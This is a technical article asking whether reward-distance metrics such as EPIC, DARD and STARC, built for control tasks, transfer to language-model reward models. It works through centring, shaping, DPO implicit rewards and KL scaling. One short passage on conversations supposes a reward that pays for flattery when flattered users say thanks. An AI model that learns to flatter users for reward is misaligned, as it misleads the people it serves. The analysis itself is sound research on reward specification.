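# Whether reward-distance metrics transfer to language-model reward models

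## Reward models, the KL penalty and the EPIC distance

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, as defined by a reward function. For a board game, the designer can write a function that gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but nobody can write down a function that scores how helpful an answer is. Developers of language models therefore train a second neural network, the reward model, to imitate human judgements of quality, and then train the language model to score well on it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for the designer's objectives. A proxy can be wrong, and two proxies built from different data can disagree, so a measure of the distance between two reward functions would be useful.

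Reward-distance metrics take two reward functions and, without training anything on either, return a number that should be zero when both would lead to the same behaviour. The best known, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), dates from 2020, and its inventors tested it on mazes and simulated robots. A reward model for text reads a prompt and a whole response and returns one score, instead of scoring each move in a sequence. Developers also use it in a training procedure that EPIC's inventors did not design the metric for.

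### From preference pairs to a reward model

Relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. So human labellers see a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to a hidden score $r(x,y)$ for each response $y$:

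$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, labellers should prefer each half the time. If one scores 1 higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. This is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

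*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT. The team took a language model that had already learned from human demonstrations, removed the final layer, which produces word probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch element prevented this. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy.

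The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves it unchanged. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, but this fixes a single overall constant, while the loss leaves one free constant for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues define two reward models as equivalent if $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$, meaning that they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent reward models predict the same preferences. Because the loss does not fix this amount, it gives no basis for judging whether a poem that scores 3.1 is better than an answer about tax that scores 1.4.

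### Training the language model

In this setting the language model is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a distribution over responses given a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned from demonstrations, and the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

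The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

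One can solve this objective exactly. Divide it by $\beta$, flip the sign and pull the reward inside the logarithm, and for each prompt the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the KL-optimal policy. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. The KL-optimal policy therefore does not depend on the constant that preference data leave undetermined,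 and no sensible distance between reward models should depend on it either.

What the reward does to any two responses is easiest to see in log odds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the closed form as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

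Suppose $y_1$ is the better response and scores 1 higher, but the reference policy produces $y_2$ twenty times as often. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of $y_1$ relative to $y_2$ rises by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the KL-optimal policy still produces the worse response about 2.7 times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the policy strongly favours the better response. So even when a reward model ranks the pair correctly, the exactly optimal policy can favour the worse response. Yang and colleagues note that this is not a malfunction, since the objective asks for a compromise between reward and closeness to the reference. This matters for comparing reward models because the trained policy always depends on the reference policy and $\beta$ as well as the reward.

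Developers don't compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. They approximate $\pi^*$ with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and may stop training well before reaching it. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the closed form for the reward, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x)$. This lets developers train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also means that any language model, paired with a reference model, implies a reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

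### The case for comparing rewards directly

The obvious way to judge a reward function is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and raises three objections to it.

The rollout method is slow. In a simple control task, according to Gleave and colleagues' conference slides, three runs of it took a little over four hours, while a coarse EPIC estimate took 17 seconds. Part of that saving comes from accepting less precision, since a finer estimate, with eight times the samples and thirty runs, took nearly two hours. The rollout method also mixes up two failures. If the policy behaves badly, you can't determine from its behaviour alone whether the reward was wrong or the training algorithm failed to optimise a good reward.

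The remaining objection is that good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. While the agent can reach A, it goes there and the learned reward looks correct. If A is blocked, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. The objections about cost and failed optimisation apply directly to language models. This one depends on an environment whose layout can change, and it is less clear what the equivalent is for a model that answers prompts.

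Cruder direct comparisons don't work well either. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, consider subtracting one reward function from the other and measuring the size of the difference. By this measure, a reward multiplied by a thousand is very far from the original, though in an ordinary control task it ranks all policies as before. Multiplying the reward by a tiny number and by minus that number gives two rewards that are almost identical by this measure but rank all policies in opposite orders. Accuracy on a test set has a different weakness, because it holds for the test data and optimising a reward moves the policy away from those data.

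### EPIC in three steps

EPIC is defined for Markov decision processes, in which an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, moves to state $s'$ and receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

Different reward functions can have the same optimal policies. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves its optimal policies unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition. Designers use shaping to give rewards earlier, for instance for getting nearer to the goal. Along a trajectory, the discounted added terms sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term goes to zero as the trajectory gets longer, and the second depends only on the starting state,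 which the policy doesn't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other additive change will alter the optimal policies for some reward in some environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore count two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor.

The distance is meant to be zero between any two rewards in the same class, so it can't be a metric in the strict sense, because a metric is zero only between identical things. A pseudometric allows different things to be at distance zero but keeps the other requirements. Everything is at distance zero from itself, the distance from $R_A$ to $R_B$ equals the distance from $R_B$ to $R_A$, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Because of this last property, the triangle inequality, if the true reward is hard to query, one can build a stand-in that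 is easier to query and within distance $\epsilon$ of it, then compare other rewards with the stand-in. The resulting distances are off by at most $\epsilon$.

EPIC starts by canonicalising, that is, by replacing each reward function with a standard representative so that shaping drops out:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent random draws from a distribution over states, and $A$ is a random draw from a distribution over actions. If the potential of the current state $s$ rises by 1, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ falls by 1, and so does the average reward for leaving $s$. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term for $s'$ likewise cancels changes in the potential of the next state, and the last term removes any constant shift. In the canonical version, the average reward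 for leaving any state is zero.

EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Gleave and colleagues often use transitions from an agent that acts at random. The choice matters because a narrow distribution makes rewards look more alike than they are.

What remains is to compare the values. Over transitions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, let $\rho$ be the Pearson correlation between the two canonicalised rewards. The Pearson distance, and with it EPIC, is

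$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho\big(C(R_A),\, C(R_B)\big)}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores positive scale factors, so the EPIC distance does too. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites. Because it includes a square root, small disagreements produce relatively large distances. For example, a correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22.

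Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC with a three-by-three grid. Two of their reward functions look quite different, but their EPIC distance is 0 because one is a shaped and rescaled version of the other. Two others, *Path* and *Cliff*, have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, so they could appear equivalent under the rollout method. If the floor is slippery, however, the best route under *Cliff* takes a detour, which incurs a small penalty but avoids the risk of a fall worth −4. The EPIC distance between *Path* and *Cliff* is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

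### DARD and STARC

EPIC's canonicalisation pairs states at random, so it evaluates a learned reward function on transitions that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which keeps the Pearson distance but draws the next states for canonicalisation from a model of the environment's transitions.

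Skalse and colleagues define STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of metrics for comparing reward functions. Each metric first canonicalises both rewards, which removes shaping and any differences that average out under the environment's transitions. It then divides each result by a measure of its size and takes the distance between the two. They prove that every metric in the family bounds worst-case regret (the reward lost by choosing policies according to the wrong reward function) from above and below, and that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

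### Four tests of transfer

Gleave and colleagues wanted a reward distance to be a pseudometric, stay the same under reward shaping and rescaling, take little compute, be robust to the choice of coverage distribution, and predict how trained policies perform. Four tests cover the properties that matter for reward models that score text.

A reward-distance metric must assign distance zero to equivalent rewards and only to those. In control tasks, rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the natural standard comes from the closed form of the optimal policy. Two reward models are equivalent if they have the same KL-optimal policy under the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. A metric fails this standard if it assigns a positive distance to reward models that would train identical policies, or distance zero to reward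 models that would train different ones.

For EPIC to transfer to language-model reward models, it must be computable on text and give a meaningful number. Wulfe and colleagues show that EPIC, though well defined, can give a misleading distance when the reward model is a neural network. In a simulation where an agent steers between bouncing balls, they trained a reward model to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward. A policy trained on this model did as well as one trained on the shaped reward itself, yet EPIC put the model at 0.69 from the true reward, about as far as an unrelated reward. The distance fell to 0.014 when they trained the model on randomly recombined transitions, like those EPIC's canonicalisation evaluates the reward on. They had chosen input features that make the network fragile on impossible transitions. In a robot-arm task the gap was smaller (0.18 against 0.03)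 but had the same cause.

A small distance between two reward functions should guarantee something about the trained policy. EPIC and STARC both have regret bounds, proved for control tasks. Those proofs may not cover a policy that a KL penalty keeps close to its starting point.

Lastly, the metric should predict the results of training, and in control tasks these metrics have done so fairly well but unevenly. Gleave and colleagues tested four learned rewards in a maze. Policies trained on the two at EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward itself, while policies trained on the two at 0.57 and 0.78 did poorly. The pattern held when they moved the maze's wall. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and found correlations with regret of 0.78 for EPIC and for DARD, and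 0.86 for a STARC metric built with the same norms. In the robot arm task, however, a reward model trained on preference comparisons was slightly closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than one trained by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on the preference model earned 33 per episode, compared with 82 for the policy trained on the regression model.

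## States, actions and reward shaping when the environment is text

EPIC's canonicalisation never uses transition probabilities, so EPIC can be applied to a reward model for text even though such a model scores no transitions. Gleave and colleagues left these probabilities out on purpose, so that a distance would still be meaningful after the environment changed. Computing EPIC on text requires only defining the states and actions and choosing which random draws to average over. There are two standard ways to do this, and EPIC works under only one of them.

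The simpler way to model text generation is as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The agent sees a context (the prompt), picks one option (the whole response) and collects a reward.

The other way is to treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate choice. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the new token appended. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write this transition in *From r to Q* as $f(s,a) = s|a$, where the bar joins two strings. Text therefore has dynamics, and they are unusually convenient because they are deterministic and anyone can compute them exactly.

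Developers commonly fit the reward model to whole responses, as in a bandit, but then use PPO to optimise the policy token by token. The reward model's score is added at the last token, and the reward for each earlier token is only its share of the KL penalty.

### One choice per response

EPIC's canonicalisation adds to each reward $R(s,a,s')$ the average of $\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')$, where capital letters stand for random states and actions. In the bandit reading, $s$ is the prompt $x$, $a$ is the response $y$, and the episode then ends. Nothing earns reward after the end, so the term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ is zero. The last term averages over random states and random actions, which makes it the same number for every prompt and response. The reward model ignores the next state. What remains is

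$$C(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_A\big[r(x,A)\big] - \text{constant}$$

The Pearson correlation ignores the constant. EPIC therefore compares centred rewards: each response's score minus an average score for the same prompt.

Potential shaping simplifies in the same way for one-step problems. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ becomes $-\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the prompt. Shaping is then equivalent to the prompt-dependent shift $f(x)$, which preference data leave undetermined and which does not affect the KL-optimal policy.

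This depends on the response ending the episode. If we instead treated the next user's prompt as the next state, a shift $f(x)$ would no longer be potential shaping, and the canonical reward would include the average score for whichever prompt came next.

### Responses written for other prompts

EPIC draws the random action $A$ independently of the state. That works in a maze, where "move left" makes sense in any cell. For a language model, an action is a complete response, so a random action is usually a response to some other prompt. To canonicalise the score of an answer about tax, EPIC would have the reward model score a sonnet, a bread recipe and a Python function as answers to the tax question, then subtract their average score. A reward model trained on pairs of plausible answers has had few such mismatches in its training data, so its scores for them may be unreliable. Wulfe and colleagues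 raised the same worry about using learned rewards to score physically impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting.

Fortunately the invariance doesn't need independent actions. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be any distribution over responses to prompt $x$, and define

$$C_\mu(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, r(x,y')$$

If $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, then the first term and the average both change by $f(x)$, because the probabilities sum to 1, so $f(x)$ cancels when we subtract. $\mu$ can therefore depend on the prompt in any way. One possible choice is the reference policy, in which case we sample several responses from it for each prompt and subtract their average score.

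EPIC's proof requires next states, but not actions, to be sampled independently of the current state. In a multi-step problem, $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ contains the average potential of the next state, which must be the same for every $s$ for the other terms to cancel it. A one-step problem has no later state, so this requirement doesn't arise.

Centring was common before anyone thought of it as a canonicalisation. Rafailov et al. (2023) mention that earlier work normalised rewards to average zero for each prompt, to reduce their variance.

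Any $\mu$ preserves the invariance, but different choices of $\mu$ give different distances. If the responses under comparison are sensible answers and the baseline comes from mismatched ones, the canonical reward is the centred reward plus a gap, which is how much higher sensible answers to that prompt score on average than irrelevant text. This gap affects the correlation. For example, two reward models might score three sensible answers to each of two prompts in opposite orders, with centred scores of (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) on both prompts. If the gap is 10 on one prompt and 2 on the other for both models, their canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.92, even though the models rank the kind of answers a trained policy is likely to write in opposite orders. Centring under the same distribution that supplies the responses removes the gap, but that distribution still has to be chosen.

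### Why raw scores mislead

Correlating the raw scores of two reward models over many prompts and responses, without centring them first, can be misleading. The table shows an example with two prompts and three responses to each.

| Reward models | Scores on prompt 1 | Scores on prompt 2 | Raw correlation | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preferences | A: 0, 1, 2; B: 5, 6, 7 | A: 0, 1, 2; B: −5, −4, −3 | 0.16 | 1 |
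| Opposite preferences | A: 9, 10, 11; B: 11, 10, 9 | A: −11, −10, −9; B: −9, −10, −11 | 0.99 | −1 |

In the top row, B's scores equal A's plus 5 on one prompt and A's minus 5 on the other. The two models predict identical preferences and have identical KL-optimal policies, yet the Pearson distance between their raw scores is 0.65, close to the 0.71 for unrelated rewards. In the bottom row, the models disagree about every pair of responses to the same prompt, but the raw distance is only 0.08.

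In the bottom row, each model's squared deviations from its mean add up to 604, with 600 from the difference between the two prompts and 4 from differences among responses to the same prompt. The products of the two models' deviations add up to 600 − 4 = 596, so the correlation is 596/604. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the prompt offsets, which the preference loss does not determine. In the top row, B's offsets contribute 150 of its 154 in squared deviations, but A has no offsets, so B's add nothing to the sum of products.

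With offsets of $c$ and $-c$ in place of 10 and −10, the raw correlation in the bottom row is

$$\rho = \frac{6c^2 - 4}{6c^2 + 4}$$

It is −1 when $c = 0$, 0.2 when $c = 1$ and 0.99 when $c = 10$. The preferences and the KL-optimal policies stay the same as $c$ changes.

Gleave and colleagues had already described this failure outside language. They compared EPIC with several baselines, including Episode Return Correlation (ERC), which takes the total reward of each episode under two reward functions and computes the Pearson distance between the totals. For a language model, the total reward of an episode is the response's score, so ERC is the raw correlation in the table converted to a distance. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping does not affect ERC if all episodes share the same start state and the same end state. With several start states, shaping can move ERC to arbitrary values.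 In a simulation where an agent speeds up or slows down along a line to reach the origin, ERC gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

Every prompt is a different start state, so ERC works poorly for language. Centring fixes this by comparing a response's total reward only with the totals of other responses to the same prompt. Centred ERC is the same calculation as EPIC in the bandit reading.

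### The same number from pairs of responses

One can also get the centred correlation without computing any averages per prompt. Draw a prompt, draw two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to it independently from $\mu$, and record the score difference under each reward model, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$. Either response is equally likely to come first, so both differences average zero. For a fixed prompt, the average of $\Delta_A\Delta_B$ is twice the covariance of the two models' scores, and the average of $\Delta_A^2$ is twice the variance of A's scores. The twos cancel:

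$$\rho(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B \mid x)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_A \mid x)\big]\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_B \mid x)\big]}}$$

The right-hand side is the correlation of the centred rewards. Predicted preferences and the KL-optimal policy depend only on score differences, so this correlation uses only the part of a reward model that affects training.

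Preference datasets usually store the preferred response first, so the reward differences average above zero. Standard software subtracts that average before computing a correlation, so the result is not the centred correlation. Entering every pair in both orders fixes this because it makes the average zero. A prompt with $n$ responses also contributes $n$ times as much to a sum over all pairs as to a sum over centred scores, so the two calculations weight prompts differently if $n$ varies.

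Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by the same positive factor leaves the centred correlation unchanged, but using a different factor for each prompt changes it. If B copies A on one prompt and triples A's centred scores on another, the correlation in the example falls to 0.89. It should fall, because the two models would train different policies. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that scaling the reward by a prompt-dependent factor has the same effect on the optimal policy as using a different KL coefficient for each prompt.

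### One choice per token

In the token-level reading, EPIC samples next states independently of the current state. It might pair the current text "The capital of France is" and the token "Paris" with a next state that is part of a soup recipe. No language model can make that transition, and the same is true of almost every triple that EPIC samples.

Gleave and colleagues accepted impossible transitions in control tasks because they might become possible in deployment, for example if someone moved a wall. This reason doesn't apply to text, because appending a given token to a text always gives the same longer text.

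A reward model also has no way to score such a triple, because it reads a single text. One could show it the random next state, or show it the current text plus the random token. Neither works when the reward comes only at the end of a response:

- If the reward model scores the random next state, the average $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ is the same number for every current text. Subtracting it removes nothing specific to the prompt.
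- If it scores the current text plus a random token, the token is the end marker with some small probability $p$, and otherwise the reward is zero. At the last step of a response, the average is $p$ times that response's own score, and subtracting it leaves $(1-p)$ times the raw score.

Either way, the canonical reward on the transition that ends a response is the raw score, up to a constant and a positive factor. On those transitions, EPIC would again give the opposite reward models in the table a correlation of 0.99. The proof that EPIC ignores shaping doesn't apply here, because it assumes that shaping changes the reward consistently on all triples, including impossible ones, so the change has to depend on the potential of the state the agent leaves. A reward model's offset depends instead on whichever prompt is in its input.

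DARD, which draws next states from a transition model, looks more promising because the transition model for text is known exactly and doesn't have to be learned. But one of its terms uses the reward for moving from one possible next state to a continuation of a different one. If the text is "The cat" and the next token is "sat", that term might include the reward for going from "The cat ran" to "The cat sat down". Wulfe and colleagues accept this in robotics because such a jump is close to physically possible, and their learned rewards were robust to the small errors. A language model that only appends tokens can't replace "ran" with "sat".

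### Why only the totals matter

A token-level canonicalisation is unnecessary for text. When there is no discount and the potential is zero for every finished response, two token-level rewards differ only by potential shaping if and only if their totals over each complete response differ only by a function of the prompt.

One direction follows from the same telescoping sum as in control tasks. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, shaping changes a response's total reward by $-\Phi(x)$.

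For the other direction, take two token-level rewards $r$ and $r'$ whose totals always differ by $f(x)$. Write $d = r' - r$ for the difference at each token and define

$$\Phi(s_t) = -f(x) + \sum_{i<t} d(s_i,a_i)$$

A partial text can be reached only by adding its tokens in order, so the sum depends only on the text. $\Phi$ is therefore a proper potential, provided the state records where the prompt ends. $\Phi$ changes by exactly $d$ from one token to the next. By the end of the response the differences have added up to $f(x)$, so $\Phi$ is zero, as required. This construction usually fails in a maze, because an agent can reach the same cell by two routes with different sums, and $\Phi$ would need two values for that cell.

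Without the condition on finished responses, one could set $\Phi$ to zero for every unfinished text and to any number for each finished one. Shaping could then turn any reward into any other, and all reward models would be at distance zero. In EPIC's proofs, discounting removes the final potential. For text one has to impose the condition, and the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues does so by requiring a value of zero in all terminal states.

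The discount matters because the total reward for a response should equal the reward model's score. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a score that arrives after 100 tokens keeps about 37% of its value, and one that arrives after 500 tokens keeps less than 1%. Training with human feedback typically uses no discount ($\gamma = 1$). Gleave and colleagues prove their results for $\gamma$ below 1 but say they extend to $\gamma = 1$ where the sums converge, which a length limit on responses ensures.

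For example, suppose a reward model scores a prompt with an empty response at 0.5, and after each of four tokens scores the text so far at 0.8, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.0. A shaped reward can give each token the change in score it causes, which is 0.3, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.5. These add up to 1.5, the final score of 2.0 minus the starting score of 0.5, which depends only on the prompt. Giving the whole 2.0 at the last token is therefore an equivalent reward, though the individual token rewards are quite different. The tokens' KL penalties also add up, on average, to the KL divergence for whole responses, so the training objective depends on the rewards only through their totals, and both rewards have the same KL-optimal policy. *RED* (2024) spreads a response's score over its tokens to give the training algorithm earlier feedback. Its redistributed rewards add up to a total in the same equivalence class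 as the original score, so the optimal policy stays the same.

To compare two token-level rewards, we therefore only need to add up each one over each response and centre the totals for each prompt, as in the bandit calculation.

### The reward inside a DPO model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy $\pi$ directly on preference pairs, which implies a reward $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove in the DPO paper that, for a given reference policy and $\beta$, every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of this form. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from an arbitrary reward $r$ gives this canonical reward, whereas centring subtracts the mean.

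If the reference policy produces three responses equally often, with scores 0, 1 and 2, their centred rewards are −1, 0 and 1. DPO's representative is −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69 with $\beta = 1$, and −1.89, −0.89 and 0.11 with $\beta = 0.1$. The differences between responses are the same in all three cases, but DPO's rewards don't average zero. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give their average under the reference policy as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, so implicit rewards are lower on average on prompts where training has moved the policy further. A raw correlation between the implicit rewards of two DPO models would therefore partly measure whether the two moved on the same prompts. Implicit rewards, like any others, should be centred before they are compared.

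At the level of tokens, the same paper derives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of a partial text: the expected reward still to come, minus the expected KL penalty, if the optimal policy writes the rest. The log-ratio for each token is the original reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. If the reward arrives only at the end, the implicit reward of an earlier token is the change in $V^*$ that the token causes. *TreeBoN* (2024), which searches over partial responses during generation, sums these log-ratios to estimate how good an unfinished response will turn out to be.

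Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation, an offer of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the erroneous tokens, although the preference data had covered only whole summaries. The evidence is qualitative and rests on a few examples.

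In principle, these token rewards are a complete canonicalisation, because two equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy and hence the same log-ratios. But computing them requires a trained policy, which reward distances were meant to avoid. The uniqueness proof also doesn't show that a trained DPO model is a good reward model. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit rewards generalise significantly worse than explicit reward models when the data change.

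### Conversations and tools

The argument about totals holds for complete responses that the language model writes alone, but not for unfinished text. If two partial solutions to a maths problem have reached texts $s$ and $s'$, shaping changes the difference between their totals so far by $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s')$, and nothing cancels this change. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) make this point about training on judgements of intermediate reasoning steps in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They write that the shaping term is only a constant in a bandit, but that with tokens or steps it affects how one evaluates intermediate decisions. A distance between reward models that score single steps therefore has to account for shaping.

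The state is still a text, but the environment has real dynamics when someone or something other than the policy writes part of it. In a conversation of several turns, the user writes replies between the assistant's messages. An agent that uses tools sends a command and gets back a web page, a test result or an error message. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) name both settings as directions for extending DPO.

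For this case Kim and colleagues describe every reward that has a given KL-optimal policy $\pi^*$. In the notation used here, it is

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big]$$

The expectation is taken over possible next states, so equivalence depends on how users and tools behave. For example, users might thank the assistant half the time and complain half the time, whatever it writes. Reward A ignores their replies. Reward B is the same but adds 1 for thanks and subtracts 1 for a complaint. The extra reward averages zero, so both rewards have the same optimal policy, but their totals differ in every conversation. If A's total has a variance of 1 across conversations from the same prompt, the centred correlation is only 0.71 and the distance is 0.38.

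That distance is a mistake if we only want to compare the rewards for these particular users. A STARC metric would give zero for them, because it removes differences that average out under the environment's transitions. But if users said thanks whenever the assistant flattered them, B would reward flattery and A wouldn't. EPIC separates such rewards by design, because it treats rewards as equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies under any dynamics.

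The objection that good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence about another therefore applies fully to agents. For example, suppose a coding agent can repair a database directly, which earns 10, or work on a copy first, which earns 8. A failed direct repair earns 0 under reward A and −100 under reward B, because it corrupts the data. If commands never fail, both rewards favour the direct repair. If 5% of direct repairs fail, the direct repair is worth 9.5 under A and 4.5 under B, so the optimal policy for B switches to the copy (leaving the KL penalty aside). The grid-world rewards *Path* and *Cliff* differ in the same way. On logged sessions in which every command succeeded, the totals under A and B are identical and their centred correlation is 1. Training a policy on each reward in an environment without failures wouldn't reveal the difference either. Gleave and colleagues point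 out that any method that treats a reward model as a black box, including the rollout method, has predictive power only on the transitions that the test visits.

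## Why the scale of the reward matters under a KL penalty

EPIC puts a reward $r$ and any positive multiple $\lambda r$ at distance zero. In a control task this is correct, because the two have the same optimal policies. With a KL penalty they generally don't, because $\lambda$ multiplies the reward and leaves the penalty alone:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

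The factor outside the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, and the bracket contains the original objective with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The closed form gives the same result, since $\exp(\lambda r/\beta) = \exp\big(r/(\beta/\lambda)\big)$. Multiplying the reward by four therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by four. The optimal policy depends on the reward and the KL coefficient only through their ratio, as Matrenok and colleagues observe. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this fact to put different transformations of the reward on a common scale, multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same constant.

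Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the weights in the closed form are 0.5, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.2e^2 \approx 1.48$. Dividing each weight by their total of 2.79 gives the middle row of the table. The other rows use the same scores multiplied by a quarter and by four.

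| Scores | Equivalent $\beta$ for scores (0, 1, 2) | KL-optimal policy | Average score, original units | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.25, 0.5) | 4 | (0.41, 0.32, 0.27) | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| (0, 4, 8) | 0.25 | (0.001, 0.027, 0.972) | 1.97 | 1.47 |

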